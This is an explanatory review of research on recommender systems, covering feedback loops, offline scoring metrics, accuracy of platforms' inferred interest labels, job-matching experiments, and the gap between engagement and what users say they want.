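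Chaney and colleagues then measured how alike people's choices became, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people chose ten items each and had five in common, the index would be 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should end up with some similar things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

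When the models were trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen under an ideal recommender. When the models were retrained at every step, all four common recommenders made similar users more alike than the ideal one did. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in the value users received, and it was generally greater among users who received less value.

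This simulation shows how a feedback loop can do damage, but it doesn't measure how much damage real loops do. The simulated users had fixed tastes and knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before choosing it, which leaves a recommender little room to help. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data raised value and reduced the excess similarity.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a general tool for such simulations, rebuilt the experiment from its published description and ran 400 trials of each model. Repeated training again made users much more alike than a single round did. However, the description was ambiguous, and the team chose the interpretation whose results came closest to the original, which makes the agreement less convincing.

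In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the real histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm to simulate two more years of choices. They tested eight recommenders, retrained every month, with the share of choices that followed the recommendations ranging from none to all. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item is chosen equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all choices.

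On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In one illustration, coffee purchases rose 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell 86% as the share of choices following the recommendations rose from 20% to 80%. A simpler method, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, shifted some demand to niche products instead. On Last.fm the changes in concentration were small, so the effect depends on both the algorithm and the catalogue.

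Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's consumption became less varied over the two years, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But variety fell along a similar path at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, which casts some doubt on that explanation. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own past favourites, which may account for much of the narrowing.

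### Scoring a recommender on past data

To compare models on the hidden part of users' histories, engineers ask each model for a ranked list. Suppose the hidden part of Ana's history contains three videos that she finished, and a model recommends these five:

| Position | Video | In the hidden history? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pasta recipe | Yes |
| 2 | Gardening tips | No |
| 3 | Flood report | Yes |
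| 4 | Football clip | No |
| 5 | Cake recipe | No |

The third hidden video, on baking bread, was not on the list. Recall@K is the share of hidden items that appear in the top K places, so Recall@5 here is 2/3, or 0.67.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on order. In its usual form, a hit at position k scores 1/log₂(k + 1). The pasta recipe scores 1 and the flood report 0.5, totalling 1.5. A perfect list would have all three hidden videos at the top and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. Dividing 1.5 by 2.13 gives an NDCG of 0.70. If the two hits had come fourth and fifth, recall would still be 0.67 but NDCG would fall to 0.38.

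Both scores count the gardening tips as a mistake. Ana might have loved them, but the app had never shown her anything similar. Said and colleagues regard this as the central problem. Tests on past data check whether a model finds items people had already found, and reweighting cannot supply reactions to items they never had the chance to see. Such tests also favour models that resemble the system that produced the log. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose ratings researchers often use. Because the site recommends films by collaborative filtering, tests on its data probably overrate that method.

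Another fault in how researchers run the test is data leakage, where information from the hidden part of the data reaches the model during training. If researchers split a log at random, the model may learn from Friday's events, which show which video became a hit, and then "predict" events from Monday earlier that week. Said and colleagues report that random splits remain common and that papers rarely disclose the risk of leakage. Language models bring a newer form of leakage, because they may have memorised popular datasets.

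Scoring every item in a large catalogue is slow, so some researchers rank the hidden item against a random sample instead. This can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. If a model ranks the right video 500th out of 100,000, a user would never see it, and Recall@10 is zero. But against 100 randomly chosen videos, the same video would come first about 60% of the time and would almost always make the top ten. Recall@10 on the sample would therefore be about as high as for a model that ranked the video fifth in the whole catalogue.

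Weak baselines make new methods look better than they are. A researcher may tune a new model for weeks and compare it with an old one on its default settings. According to Said and colleagues, the same algorithm can also get significantly different scores from different software packages, and the difference is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper claims. When Hager and colleagues put Baidu's test documents in random order, the list scored higher than every method in the benchmark that the dataset's creators had published.

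### Who the average leaves out

Most papers report an average over all users, which can rise even as recommendations get worse for a minority. Suppose recall is 0.40 for 90% of users and 0.10 for the other 10%, for an average of 0.37. A new model that scores 0.42 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority raises the average to 0.383 but halves the minority's recall.

Ekstrand and colleagues found in *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018) that the accuracy of film and music recommendations differed by users' age and gender. Accuracy was often higher for the larger group, but not always, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the differences.

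Chaney and colleagues suggest another reason. A model that describes everyone with a short list of numbers will mainly capture common tastes, and people whose tastes don't fit may benefit less or even be worse off. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the feedback loop generally affected users in the minority group more strongly. If that also happens on live services, a gap that looks tolerable at launch could grow with each round of training. The cause would not be visible in the log, since people who get poor recommendations may use the service less and leave less evidence of what they wanted.

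### When the best match is not the best recommendation

Job recommendations make the limits of matching unusually clear, because a person can want a job they have no chance of getting. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two field experiments with France's public employment service. In March 2022 they emailed 102,314 job seekers, of whom 18,947 opened their list of recommended vacancies and took part. In June 2023 they emailed 150,000, of whom 30,973 took part. Each list contained ten vacancies from a randomly assigned algorithm. Because every participant received recommendations, the experiments can compare algorithms but cannot show whether recommendations work better than ordinary searching.

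One algorithm matched vacancies to people's stated preferences, such as occupation, location and minimum wage. Another used past hires to predict which jobs each person was likely to get. On average, the vacancy that the first algorithm ranked highest came 4,403rd in the second algorithm's ranking.

In the 2022 experiment, the preference list matched people's stated criteria best, but they clicked on 4.2% of its vacancies and applied to 0.45%, the lowest rates of any list. They also gave its vacancies the lowest ratings. A mixed list, which kept the more attainable half of a pool of vacancies and then sorted it by preference, got the highest ratings and the highest click rate, about 15% higher than the preference list's.

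The employment service set the weights in the preference score, giving about a third each to occupation and skills and less than 7% to pay. People had also stated their criteria when they registered, and some may have changed their minds since. For both reasons, it would be rash to conclude that people don't know what they want.

Bied and colleagues used a model of job search to work out what a list should aim for. If p is the chance that an application succeeds and a is the chance that the person applies, the value of showing a vacancy is proportional to:

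p × [−ln(1 − a)]

The second factor grows with a because, in the model, people are more likely to apply when they have more to gain. Suppose a job seeker has a 50% chance of applying for a job as a museum guide, where her application would succeed 2% of the time, and a 20% chance of applying for a warehouse job, where it would succeed 10% of the time. A system that maximised applications would rank the museum job first, but the warehouse job has the higher value, at 0.022 against 0.014.

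For the 2023 experiment, the researchers built one algorithm that predicted applications and another that combined predicted hires with information on preferences and applications. Both drew about twice as many applications as the preference list. By the model's measure of value, the combined algorithm's list was close to the best possible, and the application-based one was not far behind. Relying on predicted behaviour therefore made job seekers only slightly worse off in this setting, partly because applications were so rare. That conclusion depends on the model, because the idea for the combined algorithm came from the same model used to judge it.

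Hires were too rare to compare the algorithms reliably. The first experiment led to only three. In the second, people got about 0.4 of every thousand jobs on the preference list, and the differences between algorithms were mostly indistinguishable from chance. The model also doesn't account for competition between job seekers. If an algorithm recommends the same attainable job to a thousand people, that job becomes much less attainable for each of them.

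## How accurate are the interests that platforms assign to people?

The most direct way to test an inferred interest is to show the label to the person it describes and ask whether it fits. Outside researchers can do this because Google, Facebook and several other companies let users see the interests that advertisers can target. Most of the evidence is therefore about advertising labels. A platform may choose what to show in a feed using different information, so someone with inaccurate labels can still get a good feed.

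The largest set of ratings comes from Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*. They paid 154 people to install a browser extension that collected their interests from Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. Participants rated 45,310 interests from one star (irrelevant) to five (very relevant), without knowing which platform each came from. To catch careless answers, the researchers mixed in nonsense such as "Dmxpchtn qm 14" and rejected anyone who rated it too highly.

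Fewer than half of each platform's labels were relevant, meaning they were rated four or five stars. LinkedIn did best at 42.0%, followed by Google at 40.1%, Facebook at 38.6% and Twitter at 36.7%.

For comparison, the researchers made a simple list of the 25 topics that came up most often in each participant's last two months of browsing. The topics came from a model in Google's Chrome browser, which assigns up to three topics to a website based on its domain name. Participants found 46.7% of the listed topics relevant, a higher share than for any platform.

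That result doesn't show that counting topics infers interests better. The list contained only broad topics, and on Facebook and Twitter people tended to give widely held interests better ratings than rare ones. The list also had only 25 interests, whereas Facebook had assigned the median participant 317. A fairer comparison would use the 25 interests each platform was most confident about, but the platforms don't reveal how confident they are.

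Caravaca and colleagues call assigning so many needless labels "overprofiling". People with longer profiles rejected a larger share of their labels. The researchers argue that overprofiling conflicts with European data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Even false labels can help identify someone. The researchers cite earlier work showing that four rare interests, or 22 random ones, are enough to single out a Facebook user with 90% probability.

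### How the cut-off changes the verdict

The full distribution of ratings allows more than one headline:

| | 1 star | 1 or 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing-history list | 19.4% | 34.2% | 19.1% | 46.7% |
| LinkedIn | 21.1% | 37.9% | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| Google | 23.6% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| Facebook | 29.5% | 44.4% | 17.0% | 38.6% |
| Twitter | 36.1% | 48.4% | 14.9% | 36.7% |

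The platforms' measured accuracy depends on whether three stars count as a success. If they do, every platform gets more than half of its labels right, from 51.6% on Twitter to 62.1% on LinkedIn, where people rejected the other 38%. If they don't, most of LinkedIn's labels were not relevant. The five lists rank in the same order at every cut-off, so the ranking of the platforms is more reliable than any single figure for their accuracy.

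Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, found a similar sensitivity. They recruited 82 students in Pakistan and 138 people in the United States, and collected their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Each person saw 20 randomly chosen interests and answered the question "Are you interested in X?" on a five-point scale. (Nobody rated BlueKai's labels, because the company displayed them as images that the extension could not read in time.)

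Participants gave only 27% of their labels a score of four or five, which indicated strong interest. If only those labels count as relevant, 86 to 91% of participants had profiles in which fewer than half the labels were relevant. If scores of three also count, the share of participants falls to 52 to 56%. Unlike the later study, this one found no platform more accurate than the others.

*New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, published by NC State in 2022, describes research by the university's Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das. Their 146 participants said that 29.3% of their Facebook interests were not of interest to them, which is close to the 29.5% of Facebook's labels that got a single star in the table above. If "not of interest" means roughly the same as one star, the two studies nearly agree, and Facebook looks much better in the NC State research because the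 studies define errors differently.

### Why people reject labels

Some assigned interests are wrong because the platform infers too much from an action. The North Carolina researchers also opened 14 new Facebook accounts, carried out planned activities on them and tracked which interests Facebook assigned. Scrolling through a page could be enough for Facebook to assign one. The researchers judged 33.22% of the interests inaccurate or irrelevant. The accounts had no real tastes, so this figure reflects how well the interests matched the planned activities.

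The software also appeared to ignore context. Sabir gives the example of someone who posts about disliking green cheese and then gets advertisements for it. A label such as "floods" would misdescribe Ana in the same way if she had watched the report in alarm.

Other labels may be out of date or come from sources the user has forgotten. Bashir and colleagues compared users' interest profiles with up to 100 days of their browsing history. For the median participant, that history could explain less than 9% of the interests assigned by Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate. Browsing and searches together could explain 45% of those assigned by Google. The rest may have come from older behaviour, phone use or data brokers. Some may be noise, because earlier research found that BlueKai could build different profiles from identical browsing.

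The results also depend on when researchers check a profile. In *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023) checked the Google profiles of 158 Americans after every fifth web page they visited for a week. For the median participant, the number of labels changed 28 times. Nearly all the other studies checked each profile only once.

How the question is asked may matter most. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke and Golla (2023) asked 133 people to judge, as a whole, the list of interests Google had assigned them. The median list had 180 entries, and participants had to look at theirs for at least 30 seconds. Sixty-five called the list moderately or extremely accurate, 50 somewhat accurate, 15 slightly accurate and three not at all accurate.

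86% of people found their list of interests at least somewhat accurate, although participants in the study by Caravaca and colleagues gave only 40% of Google's labels four or five stars. These results are compatible because someone can recognise herself in a long list while rejecting many of its entries. Of the 133 people, 54 mentioned wrong inferences, complaining that these came from one-off searches, searches made for someone else, or interests they no longer had.

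Before seeing their lists, people had also labelled some of their own past searches, videos and map lookups. Among those with personalised advertising switched on, only 27% of the labels they chose were on Google's list. Many of the others were much more specific than Google's, such as "Minecraft", so a label from Google can be correct even if the person would have chosen a different one.

None of these samples represents the public. Participants were mostly young, and people who care a lot about privacy are unlikely to install a stranger's browser extension. MediaPost's *Facebook Interest Category Targeting Up To 33% Inaccurate, Research Finds* reports that 65.8% of the North Carolina participants had never visited their Facebook interest profile, so most had presumably never corrected it.

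### Interests that never make the list

Asking people about the labels a platform has given them measures precision, the share of those labels that are right, but not recall, the share of a person's interests that the labels cover. A platform could get perfect precision by giving each person one label that is sure to be right, even if it missed all their other interests.

Kmetty and Németh (2020), in *How to measure musical preference on Facebook*, started from people's tastes instead. They surveyed 150 Hungarians, mostly young and three quarters of them women, who rated musical genres from one to seven. The researchers then looked up the musical interests that Facebook had assigned to the same people. The middle column below adds up the ratings above the midpoint of the scale:

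| Genre | Rated it 5, 6 or 7 | Had a matching Facebook label |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 48% | 81% |
| Hip-hop and rap | 44% (hip-hop), 43% (rap) | 73% |
| Pop | 71% | 68% |
| Electronic music | 41% | 68% |
| Jazz and blues | 28% | 32% |
| World music | 50% | 30% |
| Classical music | 22% | 24% |
| *Mulatós* | 30% | No such label |

Facebook assigned interests in rock, hip-hop and electronic music far more often than people said they liked them. Part of the excess in rock arises because the researchers counted blues and rhythm-and-blues labels as rock. Facebook assigned world music less often than people said they liked it, although people may also disagree about what the term covers.

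The percentages compare groups, so the close match for pop doesn't mean Facebook labelled the right people. Individuals' survey answers correlated more strongly with the music pages they had liked than with the interests Facebook inferred for them. This surprised the researchers, since Facebook uses page likes in its inferences. They suspect the company gave too much weight to the tastes of people's friends.

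*Mulatós* is a Hungarian mixture of Roma wedding music and techno. Nearly a third of the sample rated it above the midpoint, but Facebook had no category for it. Better inference could not have fixed that unless someone had first created the category.

### Age and gender are easier

Platforms infer some demographic facts much more accurately than interests. Reitinger and colleagues found that Google had the right gender for 145 of 152 people (95%) and the right age band for 129 of 145 (89%). Caravaca and colleagues found accuracy of 94.4% for gender and 84.4% for age. Tschantz and colleagues, using data from 2016, found that accuracy never exceeded about 75% for either. Bashir and colleagues report that Google also left these fields blank for 18 to 29% of people in the Tschantz study.

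Reitinger and colleagues suggest that the improvement may reflect their smaller sample, differences between the surveys, or changes in Google's methods. It is also unclear how many of the labels Google inferred. According to Farke and Golla, Google described its age and gender labels in 2022 as information that users had supplied. If so, the high scores partly measure how truthfully users reported their age and gender. But Google labelled two people in the week-long study as male at one time and female at another, which suggests that at least some of the labels were inferred.

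The errors affected some groups more than others. Google was wrong about all four non-binary participants. It also put eight of the 29 people aged 18 to 24 in an age band that was too old, possibly because some of them had overstated their age when they opened an account as children.

Accuracy was lower for facts that people less often enter when they sign up. Caravaca and colleagues found that Google was right about parental status 73% of the time, home ownership 66%, relationships 62% and industry of work 59%. Home ownership had only two possible answers, so a coin toss would have been right about half the time. Interests are harder to check than these facts, which each have a short list of possible answers. There is no agreed threshold for being interested in cooking, for example, so two people who cook equally often may answer differently.

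### Meta's test of its newer list

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a newer kind of profile, which Instagram's Your Algorithm page uses. A language model proposes interests based on a user's recent activity. The system then searches the user's history for events that support each interest, and drops interests with too little support. If the same events support two interests, the system can treat them as duplicates. Inferred interests can also expire as the evidence for them fades, which should leave fewer outdated ones.

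In Meta's review, 393 users gave 7,261 ratings and judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. That is more than double the share of Facebook's advertising labels that got four or five stars in 2024, but the difference is not a reliable measure of how much Meta's inferences have improved. The page shows only the highest-ranked part of a larger profile, after several rounds of filtering, and "accurate" may be an easier standard to meet than "very relevant". Meta tested the list itself, and no outside researchers appear to have published a comparable test of Instagram's list.

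Guo and colleagues also tested the language model before any filtering. Users had confirmed which proposed interests were right and added any that were missing, so this test could measure recall as well as precision. About 81% of the model's first ten interests matched the users' lists, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.40. Together these figures imply that the ten interests covered roughly a quarter of what users had listed. The low score is no great failure, because ten labels cannot cover a much longer list. However, a person could approve of every label on a short list that leaves out most of what she likes.

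### Why poor labels can still pay

A label can be useful to an advertiser even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose a maker of running shoes pays one cent each time it shows someone an advertisement. Each interested viewer brings in five cents on average, and other viewers bring in nothing. The campaign breaks even if one viewer in five is interested.

| Who sees the advertisement | Viewers | Interested | Cost | Income | Profit or loss |
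|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 1,000 | 50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | −$7.50 |
| Users with a strict "running" label | 100 | 70 | $1.00 | $3.50 | +$2.50 |
| Users with a loose "running" label | 300 | 120 | $3.00 | $6.00 | +$3.00 |

The loose label is wrong for 60% of the people who have it, twice the error rate of the strict one, but it makes the advertiser more money. A quarter of the 200 people it adds are interested, which is above the break-even rate. The platform gains even more, because it sells 300 showings instead of 100. Kmetty and Németh make the same point about Facebook's musical labels. A company that would rather mislabel some people than miss a potential customer will assign too many interests.

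However, beating random chance is a low standard. The shoe company could instead advertise beside articles about running, which requires no profile of anyone. Bashir and colleagues consider it an open question whether targeting by behaviour works enough better than this to justify the extra money and the loss of privacy.

A platform may also know which of its labels are weak. Caravaca and colleagues collected 1,477 advertisements that targeted participants by interest. On Twitter, participants had given one or two stars to 48.4% of their labels overall, but to 18.7% of the labels used to target these advertisements. The corresponding shares were 44.4% and 22.9% on Facebook, and 37.9% and 22.5% on LinkedIn. The researchers conclude that platforms weight interests internally and hide the weights from users and advertisers.

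Advertisers tend to pick popular interests, which people also rate more highly, and this could explain some of the difference. On Facebook, the median interest used in an advertisement had an audience of 180 million, compared with a median of 50 million for all the interests assigned to participants. Participants using the extension also rated the interests behind their advertisements first, so the overall figures may slightly overstate the platforms' accuracy.

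Finally, a platform can choose who sees an advertisement without using readable labels. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) examined the explanations that Meta gives users for the advertisements they see. When an advertiser lets Meta's Advantage+ tool select the audience, the explanation lists only general facts such as age, language and country, because the advertiser has not set detailed criteria. A wrong interest on the user's list may then make little difference to which advertisements she sees, and deleting it may not help. Guo and colleagues likewise describe the newer list as only one part of Meta's recommender.

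## Does what people click on show what they want?

People often do things they would rather not do, so a profile can fit everything a person has done and still be wrong about what she wants. A system that learns from clicks and watch time relies on the assumption that what people do shows what they want, which economists call the revealed-preference assumption.

People's clicks may not show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, and the guest finishes that too. He may love chips, or he may have been hoping, even as he reached for another, that the host would move the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and refilling it may make things worse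 for the guest.

Few people eat more salad than they mean to, so refilling a bowl of it would carry little risk. Some online content is similar. On a conference poster, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might well be the best. Clickbait can also get a lot of views, but people get little from it.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the story into a mathematical model. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The platform in this model aims to do what is best for the user, not to make a profit, but it can observe only her engagement, measured by how many items she gets through in a session.

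Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants more.
- **W** is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next one. They call this moreishness.

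A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until the user's reflective self has had enough. She wants the first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each item is worth v to her but takes time she values at W, so her net gain per item is v − W.

She may not be able to stop there. With probability p the last item has hooked her and she watches another, with probability p² she watches two more, and so on. The unwanted part therefore has p/(1 − p) items on average. She gains nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the two parts gives:

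benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises engagement in one formula and lowers benefit in the other. If the expected benefit of a visit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and engagement drops to zero.

Suppose that Ana's time is worth 1 per video (W = 1), a video she wants is worth 3 (v = 3), and she wants five videos on average (q = 0.8). The platform then tries out more and more moreish videos:

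| Moreishness (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Engagement | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | – | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

At 0.92 Ana would expect 11.5 unwanted videos and a benefit of −1.5, so she quits. In the platform's data, her sessions grow steadily longer and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a service heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. A platform that maximised engagement would stop just short of the point where Ana quits, leaving her with almost no benefit from her visits.

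Longer sessions can also mean that Ana benefits more. If the videos improved so that she wanted ten of them (q = 0.9) and none hooked her, engagement (her average session length) would be 10 and her benefit 20. If the platform instead raised moreishness to about 0.83, engagement would also be 10, but her benefit would be 5.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If each video's value rose with its moreishness (v = 3 + p), Ana's benefit would climb from 10 to about 11.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, then fall. Engagement can mislead even when nobody lacks self-control. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching because it takes a long time to get to the point. With v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0, Ana watches ten videos instead of the original five but gets half the original benefit.

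Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The model doesn't show whether a real feed meets those conditions, because that depends on the feed's content.

The model also defines what people want as what their reflective selves want, and it assumes that people can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who regularly overestimated this would keep coming back to an app that made her worse off.

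### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure unwanted use directly. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional and earned them nothing, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to it. They probably wouldn't pay for a tool that blocks their own apps unless they expected to use them more than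 they wanted to.

The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, its members still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less made people want them less later, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

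Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the time limits, because in the model each day's overuse strengthens the habit and increases later use. The 22 minutes is a direct measurement, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade.

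People differed a great deal. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The brief estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. By comparison, estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Most users may therefore be like Ana in the middle rows of the table, who watches more than she wants but is still better off with the app.

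People in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people can foresee their own behaviour is roughly right, at least for time spent.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short video became as popular as it is now. Participants had volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so a tool that people had to find for themselves would probably have had less effect. The researchers measured the total time spent on each app. Some of the unwanted minutes may have gone on messages from friends or web searches, so the experiment doesn't show how many were caused by recommendations.

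### What Twitter users said about their feeds

To find out whether the ranking itself departs from what people want, researchers have to ask them about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

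Participants rated the tweets from the personalised feed higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much ratings typically vary. They rated the political tweets in the personalised feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the personalised feed, so time spent favoured that feed much more clearly than people's ratings did.

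Tweets in the personalised feed were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading them. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness. Ratings of the tweets' emotions and politics by the language model GPT-4 were similar to the readers' ratings.

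People's answers about political tweets are evidence against the view that Twitter was only giving them what they liked. The algorithmic feed showed them more anger than the chronological feed did, so their choice of accounts to follow doesn't fully explain the anger. They might have preferred the angrier tweets from those accounts and had no way to ask for them, but then they should have said that they wanted such tweets, and for political tweets they said the opposite.

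Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the 20 or so, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

However, the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer tilted further towards the reader's own side.

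The researchers rearranged sets of about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from far more, perhaps including civil tweets from the other political side that people would be happy to read. But it would have to predict most people's answers, which the researchers collected directly. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row is not much like scrolling past them.

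### Quick reactions and careful decisions

If impulsive behaviour is the problem, a system that learns from snap reactions should be worse at inferring what people want than one that learns from careful decisions. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by looking at people's tendency to favour members of their own group, a bias that many don't want to have.

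In the first laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers attached names to the recommendations at random, so the names suggested the strangers' race and gender but had no connection to the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the attached name suggested someone from their own group. The others were 1.4 points more likely. The researchers then trained a separate recommendation algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the algorithm trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

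A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't reproduce the pattern in people's choices. The men's preference for their own group was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they weren't, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. The recommenders trained on these choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which can bring out a tendency too faint to see in the choices themselves. The evidence that haste makes people more biased comes only from the first experiment. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a registration of further experiments, describes plans for two runs with 1,600 people each. One was to cut the rushed group's time to one minute, because the researchers didn't know how much pressure it takes to make people choose automatically.

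Researchers also studied Facebook users outside the laboratory. Users scroll quickly through posts in News Feed but think harder about whom to add as a friend, according to a survey of 300 people. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds, rating how much they wanted to see each post by a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.19 places higher. The users' ratings showed no significant preference for own-race posts. In People You May Know, which suggests new friends, the researchers detected no bias among 436 users.

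The results were similar for 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of about 0.8 places.

Even a difference of one place in 60 was enough to rank the own-race posts that Americans wanted least above other posts that they wanted somewhat more. The comparison between the two algorithms is weaker evidence because they differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them. The questions also differed, since the researchers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not whether the user wanted to befriend them.

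On Twitter, ranking by stated preferences showed people fewer posts from their political opponents, although the findings above suggest it would show them more posts from outside their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, whereas favouring one's own race may be more of a reflex. If so, asking people what they want will remove only the biases they don't endorse.

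### Wanting quality and engaging with something else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react by instinct. The posts ranged from fact-checks and science to conspiracy theories and strongly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but while scrolling they had not engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

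The study doesn't show how common this gap is, because the final sample had 20 people and the researchers had deliberately excluded four others who showed no gap. The two tasks also encouraged different answers, since one called for instinct and the other for an ideal. A person can sincerely want more science in her feed and still enjoy an occasional partisan rant.

In interviews, the same 20 people arranged 15 posts into a feed for an invented user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Most put trustworthy sources at the top. On average, their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which seems to contradict the result from Twitter. But they were choosing for someone else, and it is easier to pick a balanced feed for another person than to read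 one yourself.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. When people can't recognise the quality they want, a platform that acts on their choices would need some other way to judge which sources are good.

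### Clicking to steer the feed

People can also misrepresent their wishes on purpose. In their review, Zou and colleagues describe users who click, like or hide items to influence later recommendations, even when the action doesn't match their interest in the item. One of the young Americans told Kim and colleagues that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a flood of similar ones. After an experience like that, a person may well avoid liking the next post, even if it interests her.

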